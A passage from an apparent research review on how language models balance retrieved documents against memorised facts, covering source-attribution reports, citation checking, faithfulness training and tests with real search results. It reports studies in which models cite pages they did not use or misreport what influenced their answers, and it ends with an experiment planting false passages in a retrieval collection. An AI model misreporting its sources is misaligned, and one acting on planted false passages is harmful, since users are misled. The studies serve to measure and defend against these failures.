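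Zhang and colleagues propose that the model instead write down what it knows, find the parts of the document that bear on those facts, and reason about any disagreement before answering. With Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced memory errors by 6.8 points and reading errors by 1.6. Accuracy on altered SQuAD passages rose from 69.5% to 86.3%. In the tests for *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, also from Xiamen University, answers had to match exactly. Accuracy there rose less on altered SQuAD, from 46.0% to 50.2%, and fell on FaithEval, from 53.1% to 49.1%.

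The objection applies less directly to ParamMute, since Zhang and colleagues did not test methods that suppress layers. ParamMute's training might also repair some of the damage that suppression causes. In the comparison above, ParamMute scored slightly higher than the untrained model on altered SQuAD, so that result shows no sign of worse reading comprehension.

The evidence of harm to other abilities is stronger. When Huang and colleagues fully suppressed the chosen layers, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 64 to 10. Those layers clearly do more than store facts that might contradict a document. A shop's assistant would need some of the same mathematical ability to work out whether a customer who bought a coat on the 20th can still return it on the 5th.

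## Whether a model can say which source it used

A shop's customer has no access to the network's activations, so they can't take measurements inside it and can only ask the assistant whether "30 days" came from the returns page or from its own knowledge. The hardest case is still a page that agrees with the model's memory, because a model given a document naming Paris as the capital of France might have answered "Paris" without it.

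KAFT's "from context" tags and the two labelled answers in *DisentQA* came close to reports of which source a model used, but most research on such reports is from 2026.

### Citations for remembered facts

Many products attach citations to their answers, and readers will assume that a cited statement came from the cited page. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested this assumption on six open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered factual questions from five retrieved passages and added citations. The researchers then picked a date or number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. They counted the claim as coming from the passages if the new answer gave the false value, and from memory if it kept the original value, which no passage now contained.

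By this test, memory produced between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims. In the Qwen2.5 family, the share rose from 1.2% in the smallest model to 13.3% in the largest. The four models with at least 3 billion parameters cited a passage for 89% to 100% of their remembered claims. They did so about as often for claims that came from the passages, so a citation is almost no evidence of where a claim came from.

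How often a model answers from memory depends on how the passage was edited. Qwen2.5-7B stuck to its memory 4.6% of the time when the false date was 2 to 5 years from the true one, and 16.3% of the time when it was 120 to 200 years away. Models seem to fall back on memory when a page looks wrong, so the rate for ordinary, correct pages is uncertain. The researchers also left titles unedited at first, so a model could still read the true year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". This roughly doubled the apparent use of memory, and other studies that swap facts in passages may have the same flaw.

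Developers often check citations with a program that judges whether the cited page supports the claim. Abbas and colleagues found that such programs could not tell remembered claims from the rest. The main checker's AUC was between 0.45 and 0.55. AUC is the chance that a method scores a random case of one kind higher than a random case of the other, so 0.5 is guessing. The researchers argue that no check of this kind can work, because a model answering from memory will cite a page that agrees with it. Their argument holds for ordinary pages, but the edited passages in this experiment no longer contained the remembered value, so a good checker should have caught the mismatch. The result mostly shows that these checkers are poor at noticing a changed number.

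Of the ten methods compared, the best measured how much the passages changed the model's probabilities at the disputed value. Its average AUC was 0.79, but it mainly detected whether the model already knew the value. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value without any passages for 220 of 425 claims, yet it followed the edited passages on 191 of those 220.

Those 191 claims are ambiguous in the same way as an answer that matches the shop's 30-day page. Removing the passages suggests that the model used memory, while editing them suggests that it used the passages. The two tests disagree on almost half of all the claims, so anyone scoring a source report must first decide which test defines the right answer.

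### What a source report depends on

Afendulev and colleagues studied how models produce reports of which source they used, testing two OLMo and two Qwen3 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They began with 155 simple facts of eight kinds, such as capitals, authors and chemical symbols. The model read a one-sentence document, answered a question, and then said in one word whether the answer came from the document ("context") or from its own knowledge ("knowledge"). The researchers instructed it to follow a relevant document even if the document contradicted what it knew, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge.

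| Document | Expected answer | Expected report |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | knowledge |

The experiments rely on how a transformer stores what it has read. Every attention layer computes a key and a value for each token. When the model processes later tokens, it uses the key to determine how much to attend to the earlier token, and takes in information from its value. The model caches all the keys and values so that it doesn't have to recompute them. A token's key and value depend on everything that came before it, so the cached keys and values for the word "France" in the question are different after a sentence about Paris than after one about snow.

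The researchers considered three ways a model could produce its report. It could reread the document, judge whether its answer fits what it learned in training, or read a trace that it left in the cache while answering.

To test whether the models reread the document when reporting their source, they waited until the model had answered, removed the document from the cache or replaced it with another one, and then asked for the source. This changed 0% of the reports on all four models. The models could read the replacement document, since they could quote it. When a model had answered "Paris" from memory and the new document stated that the capital was Paris, the model still reported "knowledge".

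Next, they took two runs with the same question and answer but different documents, and copied the stored state of the question and answer from one run into the other. Every report changed to match the run the state came from. As a control, they copied state between runs with the same kind of document, and no report changed. The answer was "Paris" throughout, so the change can't be explained by the model judging the answer against its memory. The trace seems to be spread over the question and the answer, because copying only the question's state changed most reports, but just 30% in one comparison on the larger OLMo model.

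On the two smaller models, the researchers also changed the report by steering, which means adding a fixed direction to the stored values. For each layer, the direction is

d = mean( V_supporting − V_irrelevant ),

where V_supporting and V_irrelevant are the average stored values after a document that supports the answer and after an irrelevant one. They calculated it from some kinds of fact and tested it on others. The edited value is

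V′ = V ± αd,

with a plus sign to push the report towards "context" and a minus sign to push it towards "knowledge". At α = 3, this reversed 98.9% to 100% of reports for each kind of document, while random directions of the same size reversed at most 1.1%.

Steering at α = 1, the size of the natural difference between the two conditions, reversed between 0% and 43% of reports. A further experiment makes it less likely that the stronger push creates an artificial state. When the researchers copied only the part of another run's keys and values that lay along such directions, without amplifying it, 97.9% of reports changed on OLMo and 100% on Qwen. Almost none changed when they copied everything except that part.

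The same directions also affect the answer. When the researchers applied them while the model was still answering, 51% to 85% of answers switched to the other source, even though the instructions favoured the original one. This resembles the switch that Minder and colleagues found, and it suggests that the state behind the model's report of its source is related to the state that selects the source.

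### Using a document or merely having one

These experiments show that a model's report of its source depends on what happened while it was answering. Accurate reports require this dependence, but the experiments do not measure accuracy, because the researchers kept only runs with the expected answer and report. At least 92% of runs passed this filter in every condition except one, where OLMo-3-7B often refused to answer. The facts were simple and the source question had a single wording, but the cache experiments also worked on Wikipedia paragraphs, where 97.2% to 100% of reports followed the copied state.

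It is also unclear what the trace records. The direction comes from comparing supporting documents with irrelevant ones, which differ both in whether the answer was available in the document and in whether the model used it. The researchers tried to separate these two differences by keeping the same false document and changing only the instruction to trust it. The resulting direction also changed many reports, but on Qwen it almost never changed "knowledge" to "context". The researchers conclude that the trace may record availability, use or both.

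The expected report for the supporting document is debatable. The models also answered "Paris" after the sentence about snow, so by the removal test the answer came from memory. But they answered "Tokyo" after the false document, so by the editing test it came from the document. The study's expected report is "context", which agrees with the editing test.

### Detecting memory without asking the model

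A developer might prefer to detect the source directly. Brink and colleagues trained their probes on examples with only one source available, which leaves out the case where both agree. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, address that case. Their method runs a model with the document and without it, then compares the hidden states at the last token. For each layer, the score is

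s = v · (h_with − h_without),

where h_with and h_without are the two hidden states and v is the direction in which such differences vary most. A classifier combines these scores with some measures of the output, which turn out to add almost nothing.

On nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the classifier's AUC was between 0.71 and 0.95, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for the best methods based on the probability of the document's text. But the classifier predicts whether the document was in the model's training data, not which source the model used. A model could have been trained on the shop's returns page and still have taken the 30-day figure from the copy in its context. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their result as a basis for later work.

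The method is doubtful even as a detector of training data. The study treats Wikipedia passages from before March 2017 as training data and passages from after February 2018 as new to the models. All nine models came out in 2024, so they had probably trained on many of the newer passages too. The classifier may partly be distinguishing older text from newer text. Matching the two groups by topic changed the AUC by at most 0.06, but the groups still differed in age. The signal also collapsed on another set of Wikipedia passages.

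Attribution methods score each passage by how much it contributes to the answer. Most remove text and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. If the assistant already remembers 30 days, removing the 30-day page makes little difference, so the page gets a low score. The page about delivery charges also gets a low score, but because it is irrelevant.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested four such methods on 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Each question came with three passages from texts the researchers had fine-tuned the model on and three from texts they had held back. They used each method's scores to guess which passages came from the fine-tuning texts. The guesses were right about half the time, about what chance would give, and the best method reached 52%. Changing the cut-off for the scores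 didn't help.

The labels again describe what the model had trained on, not where its answer came from, and nobody designed these methods to separate the two. Abbas and colleagues used labels based on the model's behaviour and still found removal methods weak. Scoring passages by removing them one at a time gave AUCs of 0.54 to 0.67. ContextCite, which Trinh and colleagues tested, scored 0.51.

### Naming the document behind a memory

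If an assistant truthfully reports that an answer came from "my own knowledge", the customer has nothing to check. The report would be more useful if the assistant could name the training document it learned the fact from. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to train a small model, TinyLlama, to do this.

The researchers wrote 100,000 short documents about invented people and gave each document a code made from the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". Each fact appeared in only one document, so it had only one possible source. The model first trained on all the documents with their codes included. It then trained on questions about half of the documents, with the answer and the code as the target. The researchers tested it on questions about the other half.

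When the code followed every sentence in the first stage, the model named the right document for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly. The figure was 39.8% with random numbers as codes, so the model wasn't simply guessing from the surnames. When the code appeared only once per document, the model failed, apparently because it linked the code to the document as a whole rather than to each fact. Having the model recite the rest of the document before giving the code largely solved this.

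Repeating the codes made the training text about 80% longer and made the model worse at predicting ordinary English. The method also required each document to appear in the training text with its sentences in several orders.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, used real documents from Wikipedia, the web and scientific archives, with titles instead of codes. Adding the title to the text was no longer enough, and only 2.4% of Qwen2.5-7B's citations were right on questions about scientific papers. The researchers then generated practice questions, some asking for facts from a named document and others for an answer with its sources. This raised the figure to 32.6%, but the practice material was about seven times as long as the original documents. Without this training, GPT-4.1 scored 93% for its answers to the same questions but got none of the citations right, although the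 researchers could not restrict it to valid titles as they did the other models.

Some of these scores share a problem with ordinary citations. On the Wikipedia and web questions, a citation counts as right if the document supports the statement, even if the model learned the fact elsewhere. The clearest results come from fictional documents written for the test, whose contents the model could not have learned from another source. The score on these rose from 2.4% to 24.4%.

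Citations from memory could complement search. The model's own citations were better than those from retrieved documents when the search results were poor, and worse when the results were good. A customer who learned that "30 days" came from last year's returns page could at least check whether the policy had changed. But neither study trained the model to report whether it had used its memory or a retrieved page.

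### Training the report itself

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) trained models to report which supplied information they had used, and scored those reports. Each answer had to end with a line naming any supplied information it depended on, or "none". The information was usually a suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure."

The researchers used the removal test to decide whether the line was right. They had the model answer each question four more times without the information. The information mattered if the model gave its answer when it was present and at most once in the four attempts without it. It did not matter if the model gave a different answer, or gave the same one at least three times without it. They dropped the cases in between. The score is

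balanced accuracy = ½ · (share credited when it mattered + share not credited when it didn't),

so a model that always credits the information, or never does, gets 0.50.

The table shows results for user suggestions on 1,708 questions. "Trained" refers to the researchers' method, CREDIT.

| Model | Credited when it mattered | Credited when it did not | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
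| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 56% | 19% | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained | 74% | 12% | 0.81 |

Most of the eleven commercial models in the study rarely reported that a suggestion had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini often credited suggestions, but almost regardless of whether they had affected its answer. After training, two small open models did better than all eleven.

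CREDIT fine-tunes a model on its own responses, with only the final line corrected to match the removal test. The training examples cover user suggestions, retrieved passages, search-tool results and answers from another AI. On a smaller test set, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.86. The same training with shuffled labels left it at 0.50, so the gain did not come from learning the format. The untrained model barely improved when instructed to name only information that had changed its answer.

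The effect also depended on where in the response the model learned to acknowledge the influence. When the researchers trained it to do so in its reasoning, the reasoning scored 0.74 but the final line stayed at 0.50, so a user who saw only the answer would not have benefited.

The test closest to retrieval used passages that argue for a wrong answer to a science question. Before this training, Qwen3-8B credited the passage in 98% of cases where it affected the answer and 65% of cases where it did not. Across three training runs, these figures fell to 86–92% and 21–38%, and balanced accuracy rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84. Training on user suggestions alone lowered balanced accuracy to about 0.56, because the model learned to credit only suggestions.

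False information is the easier case, however, because a model that gives the same wrong answer as a user has usually taken it from the user. Just checking whether the two answers match could therefore score well. On correct suggestions, this check is close to guessing for the Qwen models, while CREDIT scores between 0.72 and 0.83. The study gives no such figure for correct passages, the case that corresponds to the shop's 30-day page.

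Most of the remaining errors occur when the user suggests an answer the model would have given anyway. This was true in 48 of the 50 cases the researchers examined in which the model wrongly credited the user. Asked how many houses a game of Monopoly contains, the model answered 32 with or without the user's suggestion, but wrote that it would not have given this answer without it. The model also sometimes fails to report a suggestion it used. After a user wrongly suggested that Patrick Duffy played J.R. Ewing in *Dallas*, the model adopted the answer and reported relying on nothing. Without the suggestion, it had correctly named Bobby Ewing all four times.

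A trained model may not be introspecting when it writes the line, and Zhou and colleagues do not claim that it is. They found that a classifier given only the question and the suggested answer could predict whether the suggestion had mattered with an AUC of 0.78, which rose to 0.87 when the classifier was also given the model's line. Much of the accuracy could therefore come from judging which questions are hard for the model.

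CREDIT's targets also conflict with the reports that Afendulev and colleagues expected. If a document says "Paris" and the model would have said "Paris" anyway, CREDIT trains it to report that it relied on nothing, whereas Afendulev and colleagues expected it to report "context". CREDIT's report is useful for a customer who wants to know whether the document added anything, and "context" is useful for one who wants to know whether the assistant's answer would change if the document did.

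A developer who doesn't want to rely on the model's report can run the model again without the supplied information. In the CREDIT experiments, a single extra answer reproduced the labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, though this figure is slightly inflated because that answer was one of the four used to determine each label. A shop that supplies one page per question would have to generate each answer twice. With ten chunks in the context, the number of extra answers needed rises quickly, and if two chunks state the same return period, removing only one of them may not change the answer.

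## Tests with documents that a search system actually returned

Most of the experiments so far gave a model one document, which researchers had usually written or edited so that it clearly supported an answer. Real search results can be incomplete, out of date or inconsistent. When a customer asks how long they have to return a coat, the shop's search may find a page about exchanging gifts that never mentions a time limit, a page that covers only sale items, and last year's policy alongside this year's. Training on edited passages gives a model practice at choosing between its memory and a clear statement, but it may not teach the model how to handle results like these.

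### What a search returns

Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared retrieved documents with those used in standard tests. They took 1,329 claims from seven fact-checking sources and searched for evidence with Google and Bing. A program cut the web pages into paragraphs and ranked them, and the researchers kept up to five pieces of evidence per claim, including the fact-checkers' own summary. Two people judged whether each piece was relevant and whether it supported or refuted the claim. The resulting dataset, DRUID, has 5,490 claim-evidence pairs.

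Only 91 pieces of evidence (1.7%) were irrelevant, while 2,730 (50%) were relevant but did not show whether the claim was true. The two-answer T5 model from 2022 was not trained on relevant but inconclusive documents, although KAFT's training data included some.

The researchers also counted conflicts with memory by asking Llama-3.1-8B to judge each claim without evidence. Evidence that supported a claim contradicted the model's verdict 58% of the time in DRUID, compared with 97% in CounterFact, a popular set of altered one-sentence facts. Augenstein, a co-author, still describes conflicts as rare in retrieved data. The 58% applies only to supporting evidence, which makes up a sixth of DRUID, and the half that is inconclusive cannot contradict a verdict by this measure.

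To measure how much the evidence influenced a model, they compared its probabilities for three verdicts ("true", "false" and "none") with and without the evidence. If a verdict's probability goes from p to p′, the change is

Δ = (p′ − p) / (1 − p) if p′ ≥ p, and Δ = (p′ − p) / p otherwise.

The score is the average of the three changes, with the sign reversed for the two verdicts that the evidence does not support. One claim places the headquarters of the Danish Outdoor Council in Perth, while the evidence places it in Copenhagen. When the evidence was provided, Llama's probability of "false" rose from 0.69 to 0.84, "none" fell from 0.17 to 0.15, and "true" fell from 0.14 to 0.01. The score for this claim is (0.48 + 0.12 + 0.93) / 3, or 0.51.

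The table shows average scores on CounterFact, DRUID and ConflictQA, the set that Xie and colleagues built with fluent generated passages. The paper's score for each example is a sum instead of an average, so these figures may be out of 3.

| Model and prompt | CounterFact | ConflictQA | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, three worked examples | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no examples | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
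| Pythia-6.9B, three worked examples | −0.05 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Pythia-6.9B, no examples | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

Hagström and colleagues conclude that artificial documents exaggerate how well models use context. Most of the table supports this, but Llama used real evidence better than artificial documents when its prompt included worked examples. The researchers chose their prompts by testing about 21 on DRUID itself, which may explain the exception. Adding the examples changed Llama's DRUID score by more than its scores differed between any two datasets.

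About 41% of DRUID's evidence came from fact-checking sites, which often discuss the exact claim and give a verdict. Models were more likely to follow refuting evidence from these sites. Most search results don't address a question so directly. A shop's search system, for example, will seldom find an article that says whether a particular customer can return a particular coat.

### When the documents cannot answer the question

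If a retrieval system gives a wrong answer, the model may have misused the documents, or the documents may not have contained the answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separated these cases in *Sufficient Context*. They call a context sufficient for a question if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the context.

For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to determine which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille. The answer does not have to be true, so a shop's outdated returns page is sufficient even though it leads to the wrong answer. A program can therefore check sufficiency without knowing the right answer.

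In 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels of whether the text had enough information to answer the question. A common shortcut, checking whether the text contains the known right answer, agreed in only 81%. Gemini classified 55.4% of 500 questions from MuSiQue as lacking sufficient context, although all 500 came from the part of the dataset labelled answerable. A test that counted every wrong answer to these questions as a reading failure would often be counting cases where the text lacked the needed information.

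The larger models tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, answered well when the context was sufficient. When it was not, they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Smaller models from the Mistral and Gemma families often gave wrong answers or declined even with sufficient context.

Leading models still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Memory explains part of this, but models also correctly answered some questions they had failed to answer correctly without documents. An incomplete document can supply one step of an answer while memory supplies another. A model that declined whenever the context was insufficient would therefore withhold many correct answers.

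When Joren and colleagues fine-tuned a Mistral model with information about whether the context was sufficient to answer the question, it declined to answer more often but also gave fewer correct answers. They had more success with a separate small model that decided whether to show the main model's answer, based on that model's confidence and whether the context was sufficient. This raised the share of correct answers among those shown by up to 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma.

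### Training with distracting documents

Retrieval-augmented fine-tuning (RAFT) was an early attempt to prepare models for imperfect search results. Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *RAFT*, designed it for a fixed collection, such as a company's internal documents, where the model will face questions about the same documents it trained on. The training data takes four steps to build:

1. Each question comes with a "golden" document that contains the answer and four distractors that do not.
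2. For a share P of the questions, the golden document stays. For the rest, the model sees only distractors.
3. GPT-4 writes a target answer that reasons step by step and quotes the golden document word for word.
4. The model trains on this target whether or not the golden document is present.

One question is where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. A distracting passage describes a hotel in Jakarta. The target answer quotes one sentence that links the family to the Oberoi Group and another that places the group's head office in Delhi.

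The researchers trained Llama-2-7B and compared it with a version fine-tuned on the same kind of questions without documents. The table gives accuracy in percent on medical questions (PubMedQA), multi-step Wikipedia questions (HotpotQA) and requests for code that uses the Hugging Face library.

| Training | Documents in the test | PubMedQA | HotpotQA | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | No | 59.7 | 6.4 | 61.1 |
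| Questions only | Yes | 71.6 | 4.4 | 42.6 |
| RAFT without the reasoning | Yes | 68.3 | 25.6 | 59.1 |
| RAFT | Yes | 73.3 | 35.3 | 74.0 |
| None (GPT-3.5) | Yes | 71.6 | 41.5 | 29.1 |

The model trained on questions alone did worse on two of the three sets with documents than without them. RAFT avoided this drop, but much of its advantage came from the written reasoning. Without that reasoning, RAFT scored lower on PubMedQA than the model trained on questions alone. On the Hugging Face requests, it scored slightly lower than that model did without documents.

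The researchers then varied P, the share of training examples that included the golden document, on three sets of Wikipedia or trivia questions. The best share was 40%, 60% or 100%, depending on the set. So leaving that document out of some examples can help a model read, but it doesn't always. Every test question came with the golden document and four distractors, so the experiment doesn't show how the models behave when the search misses the answer.

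Another test used the top three documents from a real search. Models trained with only the golden document often did worse than models trained with distractors as well. The best number of distractors was one, two or three, depending on the question set.

RAFT's treatment of missing documents suits many products poorly. When the golden document is absent, the target answer stays the same, so the model has to memorise it, as the researchers intended. But the target also quotes the absent document, which trains the model to quote text that is not in its prompt. A shop that wants answers backed by its documents would need a different target for those examples, such as a statement that the retrieved pages do not cover returns.

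*Parametric Knowledge and Retrieval Behavior in RAG Fine-Tuning for Electronic Design Automation* (Oestreich, Bley and colleagues, 2026) compared RAFT with other mixtures of documents on a longer writing task. The model receives a short request for an electronic device, such as a spectrum analyser, and has to write a full project description. GPT-4o wrote the requests and target descriptions from about 12,000 texts from manufacturers.

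Versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained on different data mixtures were each tested with no document, with the manufacturer's text, with three random chunks of other texts, and with both relevant and random chunks. These conditions imitate search results, but no live search took place.

To score an answer, one language model split it into single facts and another checked which of those facts appeared in the target description. The table shows F1 scores as percentages. F1 combines the share of the answer's facts that are correct with the share of the target's facts that the answer covers.

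| Documents in training | Test: none | Test: relevant | Test: random | Test: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 61.3 | 62.6 | 59.1 | 62.1 |
| None | 68.3 | 64.0 | 65.8 | 68.9 |
| Relevant only | 64.9 | 66.1 | 31.7 | 61.9 |
| Relevant and random (PA-RAG) | 67.5 | 68.8 | 67.6 | 68.1 |
| Mixed and random (RAFT) | 64.8 | 66.6 | 67.3 | 68.6 |
| All four conditions | 69.6 | 68.3 | 70.1 | 69.8 |

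The model trained only with relevant documents did about half as well as the untrained model when it received random chunks. About 39% of the facts in its answers came from those chunks, compared with 9% for the untrained model and 3% for RAFT. It had apparently learned to include whatever is in the context in its answer. ROUGE, a common score based on overlapping words, rose by 3.8 points in the same test, so an evaluation using only ROUGE would have missed the failure.

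This makes the milder result from Uzunoglu and colleagues less reassuring, because their models only had to choose among given options. A model writing a long description has more room to include irrelevant material.

The model trained on all four conditions did best in three of the four tests, although it also trained for twice as many steps. PA-RAG did slightly better in the test with relevant documents and nearly as well in the other three.

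Oestreich and colleagues also separated how much a model relies on memory from how accurate its memory is. They treat a fact as coming from memory if neither the request nor the retrieved text supports it, and calculate

parametric rate = facts from memory / all facts in the answer,

parametric knowledge precision = correct facts from memory / facts from memory.

An older measure, self-knowledge, is the product of precision and the parametric rate. For the version trained without documents, self-knowledge fell from 43.5% with no document to 28.1% with a relevant one. Most of the drop came from the parametric rate, which fell from 56.8% to 37.9% because the document supplied facts that the model would otherwise have had to recall. Precision barely changed, from 76.7% to 74.1%, so the drop in self-knowledge does not mean that the model forgot a third of what it knew.

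The precision of the version trained only with relevant documents fell from 73.2% with no document to 43.6% with random chunks. The facts it stated from memory became less accurate, and it also copied irrelevant facts from the chunks.

The measure has weaknesses. The language model that traced each fact to its source agreed with people only 80% of the time. GPT-4o wrote all the target descriptions, so a trained model could score well partly by learning what GPT-4o tends to add, such as a general paragraph about the power supply, without learning more electronics.

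*ChipLingo* (2026), another project that trains language models for chip design, reports that training on specialist material can noticeably weaken a model's use of retrieved documents.

### Whether gains on altered documents carry over

*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of altered and real documents. It tested seven methods for changing how models use context, across 11 models. The models had up to 111 billion parameters, though some sizes were undisclosed. Not every method worked with every model. The only fine-tuning method was a version of KAFT.

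The tests used CounterFact, Natural Questions and DRUID. For Natural Questions, the researchers supplied the original passage, a version with a swapped answer, or another paragraph from the same Wikipedia page. A model succeeds if it gives the answer that a relevant or conflicting document supports, or keeps its closed-book answer when the document is irrelevant. On DRUID, the right response to a "conflicting" document is often "none", because the evidence does not settle the claim.

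The table shows success rates in percent for the raw Qwen2.5-1.5B model. The last method switches off attention heads, the parts of attention layers that move information between tokens, if they seem to promote the remembered answer.

| Method | CounterFact, altered | Natural Questions, original | Natural Questions, altered | Natural Questions, irrelevant | DRUID, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
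| None | 53.1 | 44.0 | 41.1 | 22.4 | 11.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 90.3 | 66.1 | 61.9 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| Better prompt | 97.2 | 63.9 | 57.5 | 32.1 | 7.0 |
| Memory heads off | 99.0 | 44.2 | 40.9 | 21.7 | 40.4 |

The ranking of the methods depends on the documents. The better prompt nearly solved CounterFact but made the model worse on conflicting evidence from DRUID. Switching off the memory heads gave the best results on both of those tests but had no effect on altered Natural Questions passages. But it also lowered success on DRUID's other relevant evidence from 84.7% to 63.8%.

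Fine-tuning raised success by 37 points on CounterFact, 21 on altered Natural Questions and only seven on conflicting DRUID evidence. On Pythia-6.9B, it raised success on CounterFact by nine points but lowered it on conflicting DRUID evidence from 9.4% to 1.4%, a drop that tests on altered facts alone would have missed.

Some of the benefit carried over to genuine passages. Fine-tuning raised Qwen's success on the original Natural Questions passages by 22 points, and a fine-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters matched an unmodified one with 32 billion on that dataset. But a better prompt alone gave Qwen most of the same improvement, and Pythia gained only 1.3 points on original passages from fine-tuning.

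A poor starting prompt probably explains much of the success on CounterFact, because it left a lot of room for improvement. The standard prompt was only an unfinished sentence, without the instructions and examples that the prompts for the other two datasets included.

Averaged over all models and kinds of document, the methods produced almost no gain on Natural Questions or DRUID. Methods that improved results with relevant documents tended to worsen them with irrelevant ones. The scores for irrelevant documents are somewhat unreliable, because about 14% of the supposedly irrelevant Wikipedia paragraphs may have revealed the answer.

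Among the Qwen models, the instruction-tuned versions followed CounterFact's altered facts less often than the raw versions but did better on conflicting DRUID evidence. Hagström and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuned models are better at answering "none" when the evidence is insufficient. A developer who chose a model by how often it follows altered facts might therefore choose the wrong one for web search.

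### How much of a long answer comes from the document

Unlike a short answer, which either matches the document or doesn't, a longer answer can combine information from the document with what the model remembers. In *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) measured this mixture in nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. They split 200 Wikipedia articles into simple sentences, gave a model 2 to 50 sentences from an article, and asked it to write about the topic using that information.

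They then split the response into simple sentences too, and a program scored how strongly the supplied text implied each one. Sentences scoring above 0.5 counted as coming from that text, and the rest as coming from memory. For example, GPT-4o received a few sentences about the Boeing 717's engines and seating. It repeated them and added that the plane can carry up to 117 passengers, and this addition counted as coming from memory.

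| Model | From the document, 10 sentences supplied | From the document, 50 sentences supplied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69% | 67% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48% | 72% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 48% | 69% |
| Phi-3 | 24% | 49% |
| Average of all nine | 56% | 67% |

Even when models were given 50 sentences, about a third of a typical response came from elsewhere, although the models used only some of those sentences. When given 25 sentences or more, they used the first quarter of the text much more than the rest. An answer might therefore omit a condition near the end of a long returns policy even if the search found the right page.

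In *lost-In-The-Later*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues developed this approach into a measure called CoPE and applied it to English, Spanish and Danish. The models grounded between 50% and 76% of their output in the supplied text. This share fell when facts were altered, but not drastically. Reasoning models used the text less than other models did, and ordinary models used it less when asked to reason step by step. Changes to the prompt improved grounding by an average of 12%.

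These results add to the evidence from short answers, because a model may nearly always follow a document on a single disputed fact and still fill a third of a longer answer with material that isn't in the document. But asking a model to write about a topic invites additions, so the proportion might be lower for a narrow question about returns.

The true share from memory may also be higher than a third, because the models had probably trained on Wikipedia and could have remembered many of the sentences counted as coming from the document. The tested models were ordinary chat models, so it is unknown whether training for faithfulness would reduce the share from memory.

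### Contradictory and false documents

When a search returns two documents that disagree, the model first has to detect the contradiction. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) tested how well GPT-4o-mini does this on 190 examples from WikiContradict, a collection of real contradictions in Wikipedia, and compared the results with those on simpler material.

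| Contradictions between | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Pairs of simple sentences (SICK) | 94.4% |
| Claims and Wikipedia evidence (FEVER) | 83.1% |
| Original and altered passages in PDF files | 78.7% |
| Wikipedia passages (WikiContradict) | 67.4% |

Real contradictions were the hardest to detect. The model found 75.2% of the explicit ones but only 53.6% of those that required some reasoning. As in the tests of context use, the model did better on altered passages than on natural ones. The test measured only whether a general-purpose model could detect contradictions, so it doesn't show how a model trained for faithfulness would answer when the passages disagree.

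Zahweh and colleagues then planted false information in a searchable collection. They made 100 documents of five passages each, and a revised version of each document with false answers in two of the passages. They uploaded both versions and asked 500 questions, 200 of them about an altered passage. GPT-4o-mini answered each question using the five highest-ranked chunks.

They also tested a check that runs at upload and flags contradictions with existing documents for a person to resolve. In the experiment, a simulated user always chose the original. The table covers the 200 affected questions and compares the order of results from an ordinary embedding search with their order after a second model reranked them. All figures are percentages.

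| Collection | Ranking | False text reached the model | Correct answers | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | Embedding search | 0 | 66.5 | 0 |
| Both versions | Embedding search | 85.0 | 61.0 | 3.5 |
| Both versions, checked | Embedding search | 18.0 | 63.5 | 0.5 |
| Originals only | Reranked | 0 | 62.5 | 0 |
| Both versions | Reranked | 69.5 | 51.0 | 3.0 |
| Both versions, checked | Reranked | 14.0 | 56.5 | 0.5 |

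The false text often reached the model, but the model rarely repeated it. Instead, it declined to answer more often, and with reranking the share of questions it declined rose from 32.0% to 42.5%. These results are much less alarming than those from the tests with a single false document, where models usually adopted the false answer. Here the original passage was still in the collection, so the model may often have seen both versions. Many of the swapped-in answers were probably also implausible, and so easier to reject.

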